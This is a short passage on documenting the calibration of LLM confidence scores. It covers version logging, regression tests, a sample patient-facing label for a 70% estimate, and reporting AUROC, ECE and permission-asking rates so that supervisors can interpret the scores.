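*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives researchers similar advice. It recommends recording the provider, model version and date, and reporting calibration before and after any correction. Researchers should also rerun a fixed set of test items whenever the model or its settings change, and pause or go back to the old version if reliability drops. A company could follow the same procedure and put a short explanation behind the label:

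> This answer has an estimated 70% chance of being right. A separate program calculated this from the model's token probabilities. We fitted the program in September 2026 on 3,000 exam questions, using the version of the model that gave this answer. The estimate does not take the patient's notes into account. The model has not been given this number.

The technical documentation should add the AUROC, the ECE before and after correction, and separate results for important groups such as children. If the model can act on its own, the documentation should also report how often the model asks for permission at each displayed score. Without that figure, a supervisor who sees a score of 70% can't know whether the model will stop and ask.
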